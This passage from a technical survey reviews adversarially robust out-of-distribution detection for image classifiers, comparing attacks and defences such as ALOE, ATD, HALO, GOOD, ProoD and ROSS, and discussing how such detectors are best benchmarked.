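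These results need stronger tests. The attacks took ten steps and came from a standard toolbox, so they apparently targeted the classifier and not the nearest-neighbour score. Doubling the budget to 16/255 doubled the FPR95. Several comparison methods also have results that are identical to two decimals for two quite different attacks, which suggests an error in the evaluation.

In HALO, Lyons Keenan and colleagues extend TRADES from classification to detection and also train on outliers altered to look familiar. HALO raised average AUROC by 0.03 on clean pictures and 0.07 under attack, compared with the next best method. ALOE, an earlier method in the same comparison, trains the network to give the correct label to any picture within the budget of a known one, and uniform probabilities to any picture within the budget of an outlier.

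Researchers still disagree about how to respond to an adversarially perturbed image of a known class. *TriScore* (October 2026), a detector for networks that are already trained, treats perturbed ImageNet photographs as a kind of OOD input and tries to flag them. For SaGD, flagging the same photographs would be an error. Neither method can report them as a separate kind of input.

### What each objective trains for

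The final table lists the target output for each of the four cells from the first section. A dash means training sets no target for that cell, although the network may still behave sensibly there. The Prior Network targets are for three classes.

| Training objective | Clean, known class | Attacked, known class | Clean OOD | Attacked OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | Correct label | – | – | – |
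| Adversarial training | Correct label | Correct label | – | – |
| Outlier exposure | Correct label | – | Uniform | – |
| Prior Network, OOD experiments | (101, 1, 1) | – | (1, 1, 1) | – |
| Prior Network, attacks as OOD data | Sharp peak at the label | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | – |
| Prior Network, 2019 attack experiments | (101, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | – | – |
| CCAT | Correct label | From correct label to uniform as the perturbation grows | – | – |
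| Attractor network | Correct label and the same picture | – (the Jacobian penalty keeps the output stable) | – | – |
| SaGD | Correct label | Correct label | – | – |
| ALOE | Correct label | Correct label | Uniform | Uniform |
| Three-target Prior Network (untested) | (101, 1, 1) | (11, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | – |

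## What if a novel input is also crafted to look familiar?

An attacker who wants a car to detect a stop sign can start with a poster or company logo instead of a road sign, if a small change makes the network label it "stop". The altered image is an adversarial out-of-distribution (OOD) input. It belongs to none of the network's classes, so the classifier should still abstain. But the attack removes the low confidence or unusual features that would normally reveal that the image is OOD.

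Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, made an early systematic study of such inputs. They point out that a single attack can fool both the classifier and the detector. Many OOD detectors rely on the classifier's confidence, so a change that makes the classifier very confident in some label usually gets the picture past the detector too.

### How small a change is enough

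Sehwag and colleagues tested two detectors for networks trained on CIFAR-10: ODIN, the confidence score with a temperature and a small change to the input, and a classifier trained to give low confidence on synthetic outliers. At the thresholds used, both detectors accepted 95% of ordinary pictures. ODIN caught more than 78% of the unaltered pictures from each OOD source. The table shows the share of pictures each detector missed after an attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255 or 16/255.

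| Source of the OOD pictures | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Synthetic outliers, 8/255 | Synthetic outliers, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 (photographs of objects) | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

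ODIN's success on noise depended on the network. On a different one, it missed nearly all the altered noise pictures.

The attack on the second detector must have missed changes that would have fooled it, so the detector may be less sturdy than it looks. Its miss rate stayed well below 100% even when the attack could change the image without limit. An attacker with that freedom could replace the image with a real CIFAR-10 photograph, which the detector would accept 95% of the time. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the network's gradients gave the attack too little information.

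They also attacked two more realistic systems. The first was a content-moderation model from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. The model labelled 30 harmless pictures of digits, clothing and noise as "safe". Using only the model's outputs, they produced altered versions that the model put into each of its four other categories, such as "explicit" and "drugs". This took about 3,000 queries on average. Someone could use such pictures to flood human moderators with false alarms. In the second test, printed custom signs that were not real traffic signs got the attacker's chosen label 95.2% of the time. That attack had no limit on how much the design could change, so the result doesn't show whether small changes would work.

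Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested stronger detectors with a much smaller budget of 1/255. The network was a large vision transformer, pretrained on a large image collection and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The OOD images came from CIFAR-10, which makes the test hard because the two datasets look similar. On clean images, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.980, slightly better than the human benchmark of about 0.96. Fort then altered 128 of the CIFAR-10 images.

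| Detector | AUROC, clean | AUROC, OOD pictures attacked at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| CLIP, comparing pictures with class names | 0.947 | below 0.10 |
| Two networks, Mahalanobis distance | 0.979 | 0.687 |
| Two networks, relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.977 | 0.786 |

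In one example, a picture of an aeroplane had a Mahalanobis distance of about 2,800 before the attack, while ordinary pictures cluster around 1,000. The attack reduced its distance to about 600, so the detector rated it as more normal than a typical CIFAR-100 picture.

### Relative distance and ensembles

Fort recommends the relative Mahalanobis distance and ensembles as cheap partial remedies. Ren, Fort and colleagues had proposed the relative distance in 2021 to improve near-OOD detection. It subtracts the distance to the training set as a whole, MD₀, from the distance to each class c:

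RMD_c(x) = MD_c(x) − MD₀(x)

The detector then uses the smallest of these values and treats a low value as a sign of a normal input. Suppose an ordinary picture is at a distance of 30 from its class and 40 from the whole training set, while an OOD picture is at 50 and 45. Their relative distances are −10 and 5. If an attack lowers both of the OOD picture's distances by 25, its plain distance falls to 25 and it looks more normal than the ordinary picture, but its relative distance is still 5. To lower the relative distance, the attacker has to move the picture towards one specific class, which is presumably harder.

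An ensemble averages the scores of several networks, so the attacker has to find a change that works on the average. With the plain Mahalanobis distance, the two networks in the ensemble had AUROCs of 0.561 and 0.549 under attack on their own, compared with 0.687 together. The two remedies also combine well. Using both still costs 0.19 in AUROC at 1/255, though. (Fort's table gives the drop as 9.05 points, but its own figures of 97.69% and 78.64% differ by 19.05.)

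The size of the effect depends heavily on which pixels the attacker controls. CIFAR pictures are 32 pixels wide, but the transformer needs pictures 384 pixels wide, so Fort enlarged them and attacked the enlarged versions. This gave the attack 144 times as many pixels to change. When it could change only the original pixels, again by 1/255, the AUROC fell only to 0.931 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.901 for the relative distance, so the relative distance had no advantage here. Low resolution isn't much of a defence for a car, because its camera takes large pictures.

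The relative distance also helped less on far-OOD inputs. On house numbers at 1/255, its AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.432, while the plain distance's AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.345.

### Why protecting the known classes is not enough

Adversarial training protects a network against small changes to pictures from the known classes, and an attacker who starts from any other picture is outside that protection. Sehwag and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the same as in its training, and measured how often it assigned the altered picture to a randomly chosen target class. The attack succeeded for 22.9% of CIFAR-10 pictures, 44.9% of ImageNet pictures and 87.9% of noise pictures.

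A mathematical guarantee for the known classes has the same gap. One digit classifier in the study was provably robust to perturbations of up to 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1. Attacks within that limit reached their target from 0.6% of digits but from 72.1% of ImageNet pictures. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers only small neighbourhoods around digits.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues illustrate the problem with points on a plane, where two regions contain known classes and two contain outliers. Training with attacks on the known points stopped an attacker from making them look unfamiliar, but the attacker could still make outliers look familiar. Training with attacks on the outliers prevented this but left the known points vulnerable. Only a network trained with both was correct everywhere the attacker was allowed to move a point from any of the regions.

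That solution exists because the regions are far enough apart. If a known picture and an OOD picture are less than 2ε apart, some third picture is within ε of both. A robust detector would have to both accept it as a version of the first and reject it as a version of the second. This constraint is more serious for near-OOD inputs. It also makes attacking both groups at once the harder test, because the attacker can move inputs from each group towards the other by the full budget.

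### Training on altered outliers

ALOE, short for adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure, trains on both kinds of attack. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced it, combines adversarial training with outlier exposure and attacks the pictures in both parts of the loss:

L = E_in[ max_δ −log p_y(x + δ) ] + λ · E_out[ max_δ −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′ + δ) ]

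Here x is a known picture with label y, and x′ is an outlier. At test time, the detector can use the maximum softmax probability or another score, such as ODIN.

The next table compares ALOE with simpler training methods. Each cell gives the AUROC on clean pictures, then the AUROC when both known and OOD pictures are attacked at 1/255.

| Training | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
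| Outlier exposure | 0.999, 0.961 | 0.985, 0.251 | 0.877, 0.029 |
| Adversarial training | 0.987, 0.948 | 0.872, 0.667 | 0.718, 0.413 |
| Adversarial training with clean outliers | 0.999, 0.984 | 0.978, 0.784 | 0.846, 0.538 |
| ALOE | 0.998, 0.990 | 0.983, 0.913 | 0.837, 0.612 |

Altering the outliers as well as the known pictures helps on all three datasets. ALOE's result on traffic signs is excellent, but the unknown inputs in that test were textures, rooms, landscapes and other photographs, with no signs of unknown classes. A car is probably more likely to confuse a stop sign with another sign than with one of these photographs.

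RATIO (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses the same objective with an L2 budget. An L2 budget lets an attacker make a large change to a few pixels, which an L∞ budget forbids. The sizes of L2 and L∞ budgets are also not comparable, because changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a change with an L2 length of 1.74.

*ATOM* (2020) selects training outliers close to the boundary between known and unknown inputs, to leave a margin that an attacker cannot easily cross. Most pictures in a large collection are so unlike the known classes that the network soon rejects them easily, and training on more of them leaves the boundary loose. ATOM adds a reject class to the K known ones and uses that class's probability as the detector's score. An outlier with a reject probability of 0.999 has a cross-entropy loss of only 0.001, while one at 0.4 has a loss of 0.92 and so affects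 training far more. ATOM alters some of the selected outliers during training but never the known pictures.

Sehwag and colleagues had already tried a reject class in 2019, with attacks on both known pictures and outliers. At a perturbation size of 8/255, adding 5,000 ImageNet pictures as outliers cut the share of altered ImageNet pictures that reached their target class from 44.9% to 7.4%. The share was 15.8% when the added outliers came from VOC12 instead, so some of the protection extended to outliers from a different source. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures fell by at most one percentage point with a single source of outliers.

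A reject class gives the same answer for an ordinary poster and for one that somebody altered to look like a stop sign, and so do uniform probabilities. This is fine for the car's immediate decision, because the car should not read either poster as a sign. But these methods would not reveal an attack, even if they worked perfectly.

### The adversarially trained discriminator

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, argue that weak tests made earlier methods look safe. Some studies had used budgets as small as 1/255, and others had attacked the classifier instead of the detector. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detectors directly at 8/255, most of the earlier defences did worse than chance.

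Their own method is the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD). It starts from a network h that already extracts features robustly, and trains a discriminator D to estimate the probability that those features come from a known class. A generator G makes artificial OOD features from random numbers z and tries to fool the discriminator, so the training data contain a wider range of unfamiliar inputs than a fixed set of outliers. The discriminator maximises

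E_in[ log min_δ D(h(x + δ)) ] + α · E_out[ log(1 − max_δ D(h(x′ + δ))) ] + (1 − α) · E_z[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

The first two terms are computed on attacked in-distribution images and attacked real outliers, and α sets the weight of the outlier term. The third is computed on generated features, which are not attacked during training because the generator is already trained to make them deceptive.

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset and perturbations of up to 8/255, ATD's average AUROC over eight OOD datasets was 0.943 on clean images and 0.693 when both the CIFAR-10 and OOD images were attacked. ALOE with the maximum softmax probability fell from 0.843 to 0.287, and ATOM fell from 0.983 to 0.067. A vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance had the best clean result, 0.995, but fell to 0.000 under attack.

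Most of ATD's robustness seems to come from the feature extractor. With ordinary features, the AUROC was 0.029 when both groups were attacked. With robust features and a discriminator trained without attacks, it was 0.511.

In 2025, Lyons Keenan and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same architecture, outliers and budget (8/255) for every method. This is more informative than comparing figures from separate papers, because there is no shared benchmark for attacks. The next table gives average AUROCs over six OOD datasets for networks trained on CIFAR-10. TRADES is the form of adversarial training that keeps a network's output stable, and it uses no outliers. HALO extends TRADES by also keeping the output stable on outliers, and it adds a term that stops the network from staying stable too far beyond the budget.

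| Method | Clean | Known pictures attacked | OOD pictures attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| ATOM | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| TRADES | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| ALOE | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| ATD | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| HALO | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

ATOM resists attacks on OOD images but fails against attacks that make a known image look unfamiliar, as expected from its training. ALOE does worse than TRADES in every column that reports results under attack, although it easily beat plain adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 1/255. The original study also drew its outliers from a much larger collection, so the budget may not be the only reason for the different results.

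ATD did much worse here than in its own paper. With both groups attacked, its AUROC was 0.955 on handwritten digits but between 0.35 and 0.46 on the other five datasets, so its average overstates how well it does on most of them. HALO is clearly the best of these methods under attack, but its AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with both attacked was 0.489, slightly below chance. None of these methods solves near-OOD detection at this attack budget.

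### Certified bounds on confidence

A failed attack does not prove that every attack would fail. A certified method instead calculates an upper limit on the network's confidence for any change to the input within the budget. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein introduced GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection) in 2020. It calculates this limit with interval bound propagation, which tracks a range of possible values through the network rather than a single value.

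With an L∞ budget, each pixel value x lies between x − ε and x + ε. A layer with weights W and constants b turns a range with centre c and radius r into one with

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. At the output, every logit z_k has a lower limit l_k and an upper limit u_k. The probability of class c is highest when its own logit is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible, so

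p_c(x + δ) ≤ 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠c} exp(l_k − u_c))

Suppose a "poster" has two pixels, both 0.5, and the perturbation budget is 0.1. The network has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(2x₁), and the logits are 5h₁ for "stop" and 5h₂ for "speed limit". Both logits are 5 for the unaltered poster, so the network gives each label a probability of 50%.

After an attack, each pixel is between 0.4 and 0.6, each hidden unit between 0.8 and 1.2, and each logit between 4 and 6, so the confidence can be at most 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88.1%. If the detector rejects everything below 90%, no attack within this budget can get the poster accepted.

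The highest confidence an attacker can actually reach is lower, at 73.1%, because the two logits differ by 5(x₂ − x₁), which is at most 1. Interval bounds are looser because they allow x₁ to be high in one hidden unit and low in the other at the same time. With a budget of 0.2, the bound rises to 98.2% and no longer guarantees rejection, although the true maximum is only 88.1%. In deep networks, these errors build up from layer to layer.

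GOOD trains the network to lower the upper bound on its confidence near a set of outliers. It loses much less accuracy than a certified classifier because it certifies only low confidence near outliers, not correct labels near known pictures. Sehwag and colleagues report that one provable defence for classification reached 66.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures when trained against perturbations of up to 2/255, but only 27.1% when trained against perturbations of up to 8/255.

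The guaranteed AUROC is the AUROC if every OOD picture gets the highest confidence its bound allows. The six ordinary signs and four OOD pictures from the first section had an AUROC of 0.83. If the upper bounds for the OOD pictures are 0.98, 0.93, 0.89 and 0.65, only 13 of the 24 pairs are certain to stay in the right order, so the guaranteed AUROC is 0.54.

In GOOD's CIFAR-10 experiments, which used a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), the guaranteed AUROC was still far below the clean one, particularly for near-OOD pictures. GOOD also detected clean OOD pictures less well than outlier exposure did. Loose bounds may explain part of the difference between the guaranteed and clean figures, but attacks that the bounds don't rule out could also exist.

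ProoD, which Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein published in 2021, avoids most of the cost on clean pictures by certifying a separate network. This network estimates the probability q(x) that a picture is in-distribution, and an ordinary classifier supplies the class probabilities p_k(x). ProoD combines them as

P_k(x) = q(x) · p_k(x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

For any picture, this multiplies every class probability by the same number and adds the same amount to each. The top class stays the same unless q is zero, so the classifier keeps its accuracy. If interval bounds show that q cannot exceed 0.3 within the budget, the confidence with ten classes cannot exceed 0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37, even if an attacker makes the ordinary classifier completely certain.

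ProoD detected clean OOD inputs almost as well as outlier exposure did. Its guaranteed AUROC remained much lower because it depends only on the certified network, which is a weaker detector. The guarantees for both GOOD and ProoD cover only attacks that make an OOD picture look familiar, so an attacker can still make a real stop sign look unfamiliar.

### Smoothing the score of a trained network

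Engineers often cannot retrain a network. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, propose a remedy called ROSS that works on a finished one. It makes 25 copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and computes an ordinary OOD score for every copy. It then takes the median score m and the median absolute deviation d, which is the typical distance of the scores from their median. The final score is

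S = min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) · (1 + λ/d)

Here t is the value that 95% of ordinary pictures exceed, and λ, usually 0.05, sets the size of a bonus for stability. Suppose t is 0.80 and two pictures both have a median of 0.90. If d is 0.01 for the first and 0.05 for the second, their final scores are 1.40 and 1.00. A picture with a median of 0.50 gets no bonus, however stable it is.

The table shows the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10, with and without ROSS.

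| Attack | Budget | Without ROSS | With ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| On known pictures | 2/255 | 0.684 | 0.777 |
| On known pictures | 8/255 | 0.279 | 0.523 |
| On OOD pictures | 2/255 | 0.578 | 0.777 |
| On OOD pictures | 8/255 | 0.038 | 0.527 |

ROSS works about equally well against attacks on known pictures and attacks on OOD ones, unlike detectors that deliberately push the score one way, such as PRO (2025). PRO lowers each picture's score before reading it, which helps against attacks on known pictures but not on OOD ones. With GEN, a base score that measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities, PRO's AUROC at 8/255 was 0.560 for attacks on known pictures and 0.105 for attacks on OOD ones, compared with 0.569 and 0.543 for ROSS.

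At 8/255, however, ROSS is barely better than chance on CIFAR-10 and below chance on CIFAR-100. The noise also worsens detection on clean pictures. With GEN as the base score, Stoica and colleagues measured a clean AUROC of 0.912 with very faint noise, 0.847 with their standard setting, and 0.588 with still stronger noise.

The idea behind the bonus is that scores vary more for unfamiliar pictures. This was true on CIFAR-10, where the deviation alone had an AUROC of 0.70. But on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet the AUROC was 0.34 and 0.38, so scores usually varied more for ordinary pictures. On those two datasets, the full method did almost exactly as well as the median alone on clean pictures, so most of the benefit there probably comes from taking the median.

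Even on CIFAR-10, the bonus cannot change which pictures pass a threshold set at t, because it applies only to pictures already above t. It therefore should not affect FPR95 as it is usually measured. Stoica and colleagues nevertheless report that it cut FPR95 from 54% to 46% on clean pictures. This would make sense if they set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD pictures and counted false alarms on ordinary ones.

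The main attacks targeted the underlying score and ignored the smoothing. An attack that took the smoothing into account, at 4/255, was slightly weaker. This is not very reassuring, because an attacker who knows about the smoothing could always use the simpler attack, so a good adaptive attack should never do worse. ROSS at least adds little computing time. With all the copies processed together on a graphics card, it took 11.4 milliseconds per picture instead of 9.6.

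### Large changes that keep the label

The attacks so far make small changes to an unfamiliar picture. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studies almost the reverse. As in the work by Nie and colleagues, the attacker starts with a familiar picture and changes it drastically while the network keeps its original label. Here the budget is a minimum:

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε and f(x′) = y

The largest changes to CIFAR-10 images had an L2 norm of 16, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 74 on a 0 to 255 scale. The changed images looked like coloured noise, but the network still gave the original label with almost 100% confidence.

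Whether the network is then right depends on who decides what the picture shows. Against the original labels, its accuracy is 100%. In a small test with five people, accuracy was 85% on clean pictures, 63% at an L2 distance of 5 and 8% at 16. The 8% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 judgements, but on most of those trials people said they could not tell what the picture was. If a picture is no longer recognisable, it is reasonable to call it OOD and to expect the detector to reject it.

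Detectors based on confidence or energy flagged 0% of the altered pictures at every distance from 1 to 16, with thresholds that rejected 5% of ordinary pictures. A Mahalanobis detector on the same ResNet-18 flagged 100% of the altered pictures, compared with 98% of ordinary PGD attacks and 70% of house numbers.

The Mahalanobis detector's perfect detection rate includes pictures it should have accepted. At an L2 distance of 2.5, people still recognised 88% of the pictures, about as many as when clean. Those pictures have a correct label, so a robust OOD detector should accept them. The Mahalanobis detector was apparently responding to traces of the attack as well as to the loss of content.

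The Mahalanobis detector also failed once the attacker took it into account. At an L2 distance of about 12, detection fell from 100% to 0%, while the network kept its original label on every picture. The same pictures evaded a second Mahalanobis detector fitted to different data, so the attacker needs to know only what type of detector is in use. On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector caught 43% to 50% of the pictures even before the attacker adapted.

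Adversarial training did not help either. One network still classified 45% of pictures correctly under ordinary small-budget attacks, but it kept the original label on every picture with the largest changes. Borji found almost no correlation between resistance to the two kinds of attack. This makes sense because adversarial training teaches a network to keep its label when a picture changes, which is what the attacker wants here.

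## How should such detectors be tested?

Detectors often perform better in published tests than they would in use. A test may leave out some kinds of input or contain far more anomalies than a real system would receive. The designer may have tuned the detector on the same anomalies used to test it, or the attacks may not have been designed to evade it. A good test therefore includes all four cells from the first section and measures how often the detector identifies the kind of input correctly. It also withholds some types of anomaly from tuning, uses both near and far out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and includes attacks on the detector.

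### Four kinds of input and two targets

According to the survey by Karunanayake and colleagues, research on robust OOD detection uses clean and attacked versions of both in-distribution and OOD inputs, but the attacks target only the detector. In research on unified robustness, the survey shows, the attacks target only the classifier, and attacked OOD inputs are left out. A detector meant to tell attacks from new classes needs to be tested against both kinds of attack.

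Tests should report results in a confusion matrix, which shows how many inputs of each true kind got each answer. To test whether a detector separates adversarial from OOD inputs, the matrix needs three columns for the possible answers (in-distribution, adversarial and OOD) and four rows for the true kinds. The fourth row is for attacked OOD inputs, which fit both the adversarial and OOD answers. If the detector calls an altered poster adversarial, the car may try to recover a label that does not exist. If it calls the poster OOD, the car correctly abstains, but nobody learns of the attack. AUROC compares only two groups at a time, so it can't show these mix-ups.

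Ordinary pictures that the network misclassifies should also have their own row, since rejecting them is useful but doesn't count as detecting an anomaly. Attacked pictures that the network still classifies correctly should have a separate row too, because otherwise a detector's miss rate could include many attacks that did no harm.

### When anomalies are rare

Suppose a detector receives 10,000 inputs: 9,800 ordinary, 150 OOD and 50 adversarial. It flags 5% of the ordinary inputs and 90% of the OOD ones, giving 490 false alarms and 135 correct detections. That is more than three flagged ordinary inputs for every flagged OOD input. The detector would still have an excellent AUROC of 0.98 if the scores for ordinary and OOD inputs followed bell curves of the same width.

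Suppose the detector also flags 40 of the 50 adversarial inputs, for a total of 665 alarms. A second stage then labels each flagged input either "OOD" or "adversarial". In the example below, it labels about nine in ten of the real anomalies correctly. But the 490 false alarms also get one of these two labels, and a fifth of them are labeled adversarial.

| True kind | Accepted | Called OOD | Called adversarial | Total |
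|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,310 | 392 | 98 | 9,800 |
| OOD | 15 | 120 | 15 | 150 |
| Adversarial | 10 | 4 | 36 | 50 |

Only 36 of the 149 reported attacks (24%) are real. If the car responded by re-attacking the picture to recover the original label, as in the first section, it would restore at most 36 labels and could corrupt 98 others that may well have been correct.

The overall accuracy is 94.7%, which is worse than the 98% from accepting every input. In a test with equal numbers of each kind, the same detector would have an accuracy of 82%, and 87% of its attack reports would be correct. The percentages within each row are the most useful figures to publish because they don't depend on the mix of inputs, so readers can use them to work out the results for the mix they expect. The share of attacks is always a guess, because the attacker decides how many to make.

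The most effective remedy is usually a stricter limit on false alarms. For at least half of the alarms in this example to be real, the detector would have to catch the same 175 anomalies while flagging at most 1.8% of ordinary inputs (about 175). The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) reflects how rare anomalies are only if the test mixes ordinary and anomalous inputs in realistic proportions.

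### Keeping test anomalies out of tuning

The 2018 Mahalanobis experiments tuned detectors on the same kind of anomaly used in the test. *OpenOOD v1.5* avoids this by using different classes of outliers for training, tuning and testing. In the benchmark's first version, some training outliers belonged to the same classes as the test outliers, which turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

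The difference can be large. Under the newer rules, a multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis detector averaged an AUROC of 0.604 on near-OOD inputs and 0.739 on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10. The 2018 paper had reported 0.991 on house numbers after tuning on house numbers. The networks and test sets also differ, so tuning may explain only part of the gap.

Even under these rules, a detector could benefit from learning what Tiny ImageNet pictures look like. For the CIFAR benchmarks, the outliers used for tuning come from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and the other classes form one of the test sets. Taking the tuning and test outliers from entirely different datasets would be stricter.

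The attacks used for testing should also differ in type from those used for tuning. A new random start of PGD is not a new type of attack, and the basic iterative method is nearly the same algorithm as PGD. It would be better to tune the detector on one family, such as attacks that change every pixel slightly, and test it on others, such as attacks that change a few pixels a lot.

### Known classes in OOD test sets

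Some OOD test sets contain many pictures that are not OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked for objects from ImageNet-1K's thousand classes in 400 random pictures from each of its common OOD test sets.

| Test set | Pictures that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
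| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole class overlaps with one in ImageNet, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay". In other cases, a picture happens to contain an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures.

A perfect detector should accept these pictures, so at a threshold that accepts 95% of known objects, it would appear to miss about 57% of Places. Contamination also penalises better networks. In one example, a vision transformer recognised a pole beside an empty desert road, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 did not recognise the pole and got credit for rejecting the picture.

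Removing the contaminated pictures from Species lowered the transformer's FPR95 by 33 percentage points with the Mahalanobis score and by 26 with the maximum softmax probability. Contamination had therefore made the Mahalanobis score's advantage look smaller than it was. In a three-way test, contamination would also put attacked pictures in the wrong row, because an altered picture of a hayfield is an adversarial example if "hay" is a known class.

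Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that nobody can automate this cleaning, because a program that did it reliably would have solved the detection problem. They built a new test set, NINCO, with 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, and checked every picture themselves. Liang and colleagues describe ImageNet-OOD, a larger hand-checked set with 31,807 pictures in 637 classes.

NINCO also shows that a detector can do well on average and still fail on particular classes. The best detector in the study, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks tend to confuse with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which they confuse with bagels. The seals can be recognised, since a similar transformer trained with more classes identified 92% of them as fur seals.

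The researchers also made 17 sets of simple artificial images, which they call unit tests. They suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images. With one ConvNeXt network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every plain black, white and grey image. This failure is realistic because a covered camera lens could produce a black image. The score failed more than one unit test on at least 21 of 26 networks, although it does well on many natural pictures.

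### Resolution, style and other giveaways

A test set made up entirely of unknown classes can still be too easy if its images differ from the training data in some irrelevant way. *OpenOOD v1.5* leaves out two popular sets, resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because obvious artifacts make them trivial to detect. Some of the very high scores in older papers may partly reflect such artifacts.

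One remedy is to take the unknown classes from the same source as the known ones. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of the Tiny Images collection, so they differ little in style. Another is to include known classes in unfamiliar styles among the ordinary inputs. The benchmark's full-spectrum tests do this with damaged ImageNet pictures (15 types of damage at five strengths), pictures of the same classes in other styles, and a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. All the methods tested performed much worse in this setting.

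Attacked pictures can have giveaways too. If a researcher saves them in a different file format from the ordinary pictures, for example, the detector may learn to recognise the format. All the groups should go through the same resizing, cropping and compression. As a precaution, Bitterwolf and colleagues gave their artificial images the same sizes and file formats as real ImageNet pictures. Researchers can also add random noise of the same size as the perturbation to some ordinary pictures. If the detector flags these as attacks, it is responding to noise.

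### Rankings change with the setting

A detector that performs best on one benchmark can perform poorly on another. The next table gives average AUROCs from *OpenOOD v1.5* for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. ASH removes some of the network's internal activations and rescales the rest.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
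|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |

ASH is the worst of the four on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour detector beats the maximum softmax probability on far-OOD images but loses to it on near-OOD ones, so a test with only far-OOD inputs would not reveal this weakness.

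Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, looked for a pattern in such reversals. They compared 22 scores on a convolutional network, VGG-13, and a fine-tuned vision transformer, using four training datasets. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training data, measured with CLIP embeddings. Because this distance depends on the training data, house numbers were mid for networks trained on CIFAR but far for those trained on Tiny ImageNet.

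| Inputs to detect | Best scores on VGG-13 | Best scores on the vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | Based on class probabilities | Based on class probabilities |
| Near OOD | Energy and the largest logit | No clear winner |
| Mid OOD | Closeness to class means or decision boundaries, and energy | Error in reconstructing the features |
| Far OOD | Closeness to class means, boundaries or neighbours | Mainly the part of the features outside the usual directions |

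Some of these differences disappear when the OOD data is split into only two groups, near and far. On the transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight scores were then statistically tied for best on far-OOD data. When the data was split into near, mid and far groups, one score led on mid-OOD data and two others led on far-OOD data.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link the rankings to neural collapse, the tendency during training for each class's features to cluster around their mean and for the means to line up with the classifier's weights. They trained a simple model to choose a shortlist of scores using only measurements of this collapse and no OOD data. When they trained it on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18, the best score on the shortlist (about 8 of the 22) came closer to the best available score than the strongest single fixed score did. The gap was 55% smaller on near-OOD data and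 80% smaller on far-OOD data. Part of this advantage comes from picking the best of eight, but random shortlists of the same size did worse. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, however, random shortlists did about as well.

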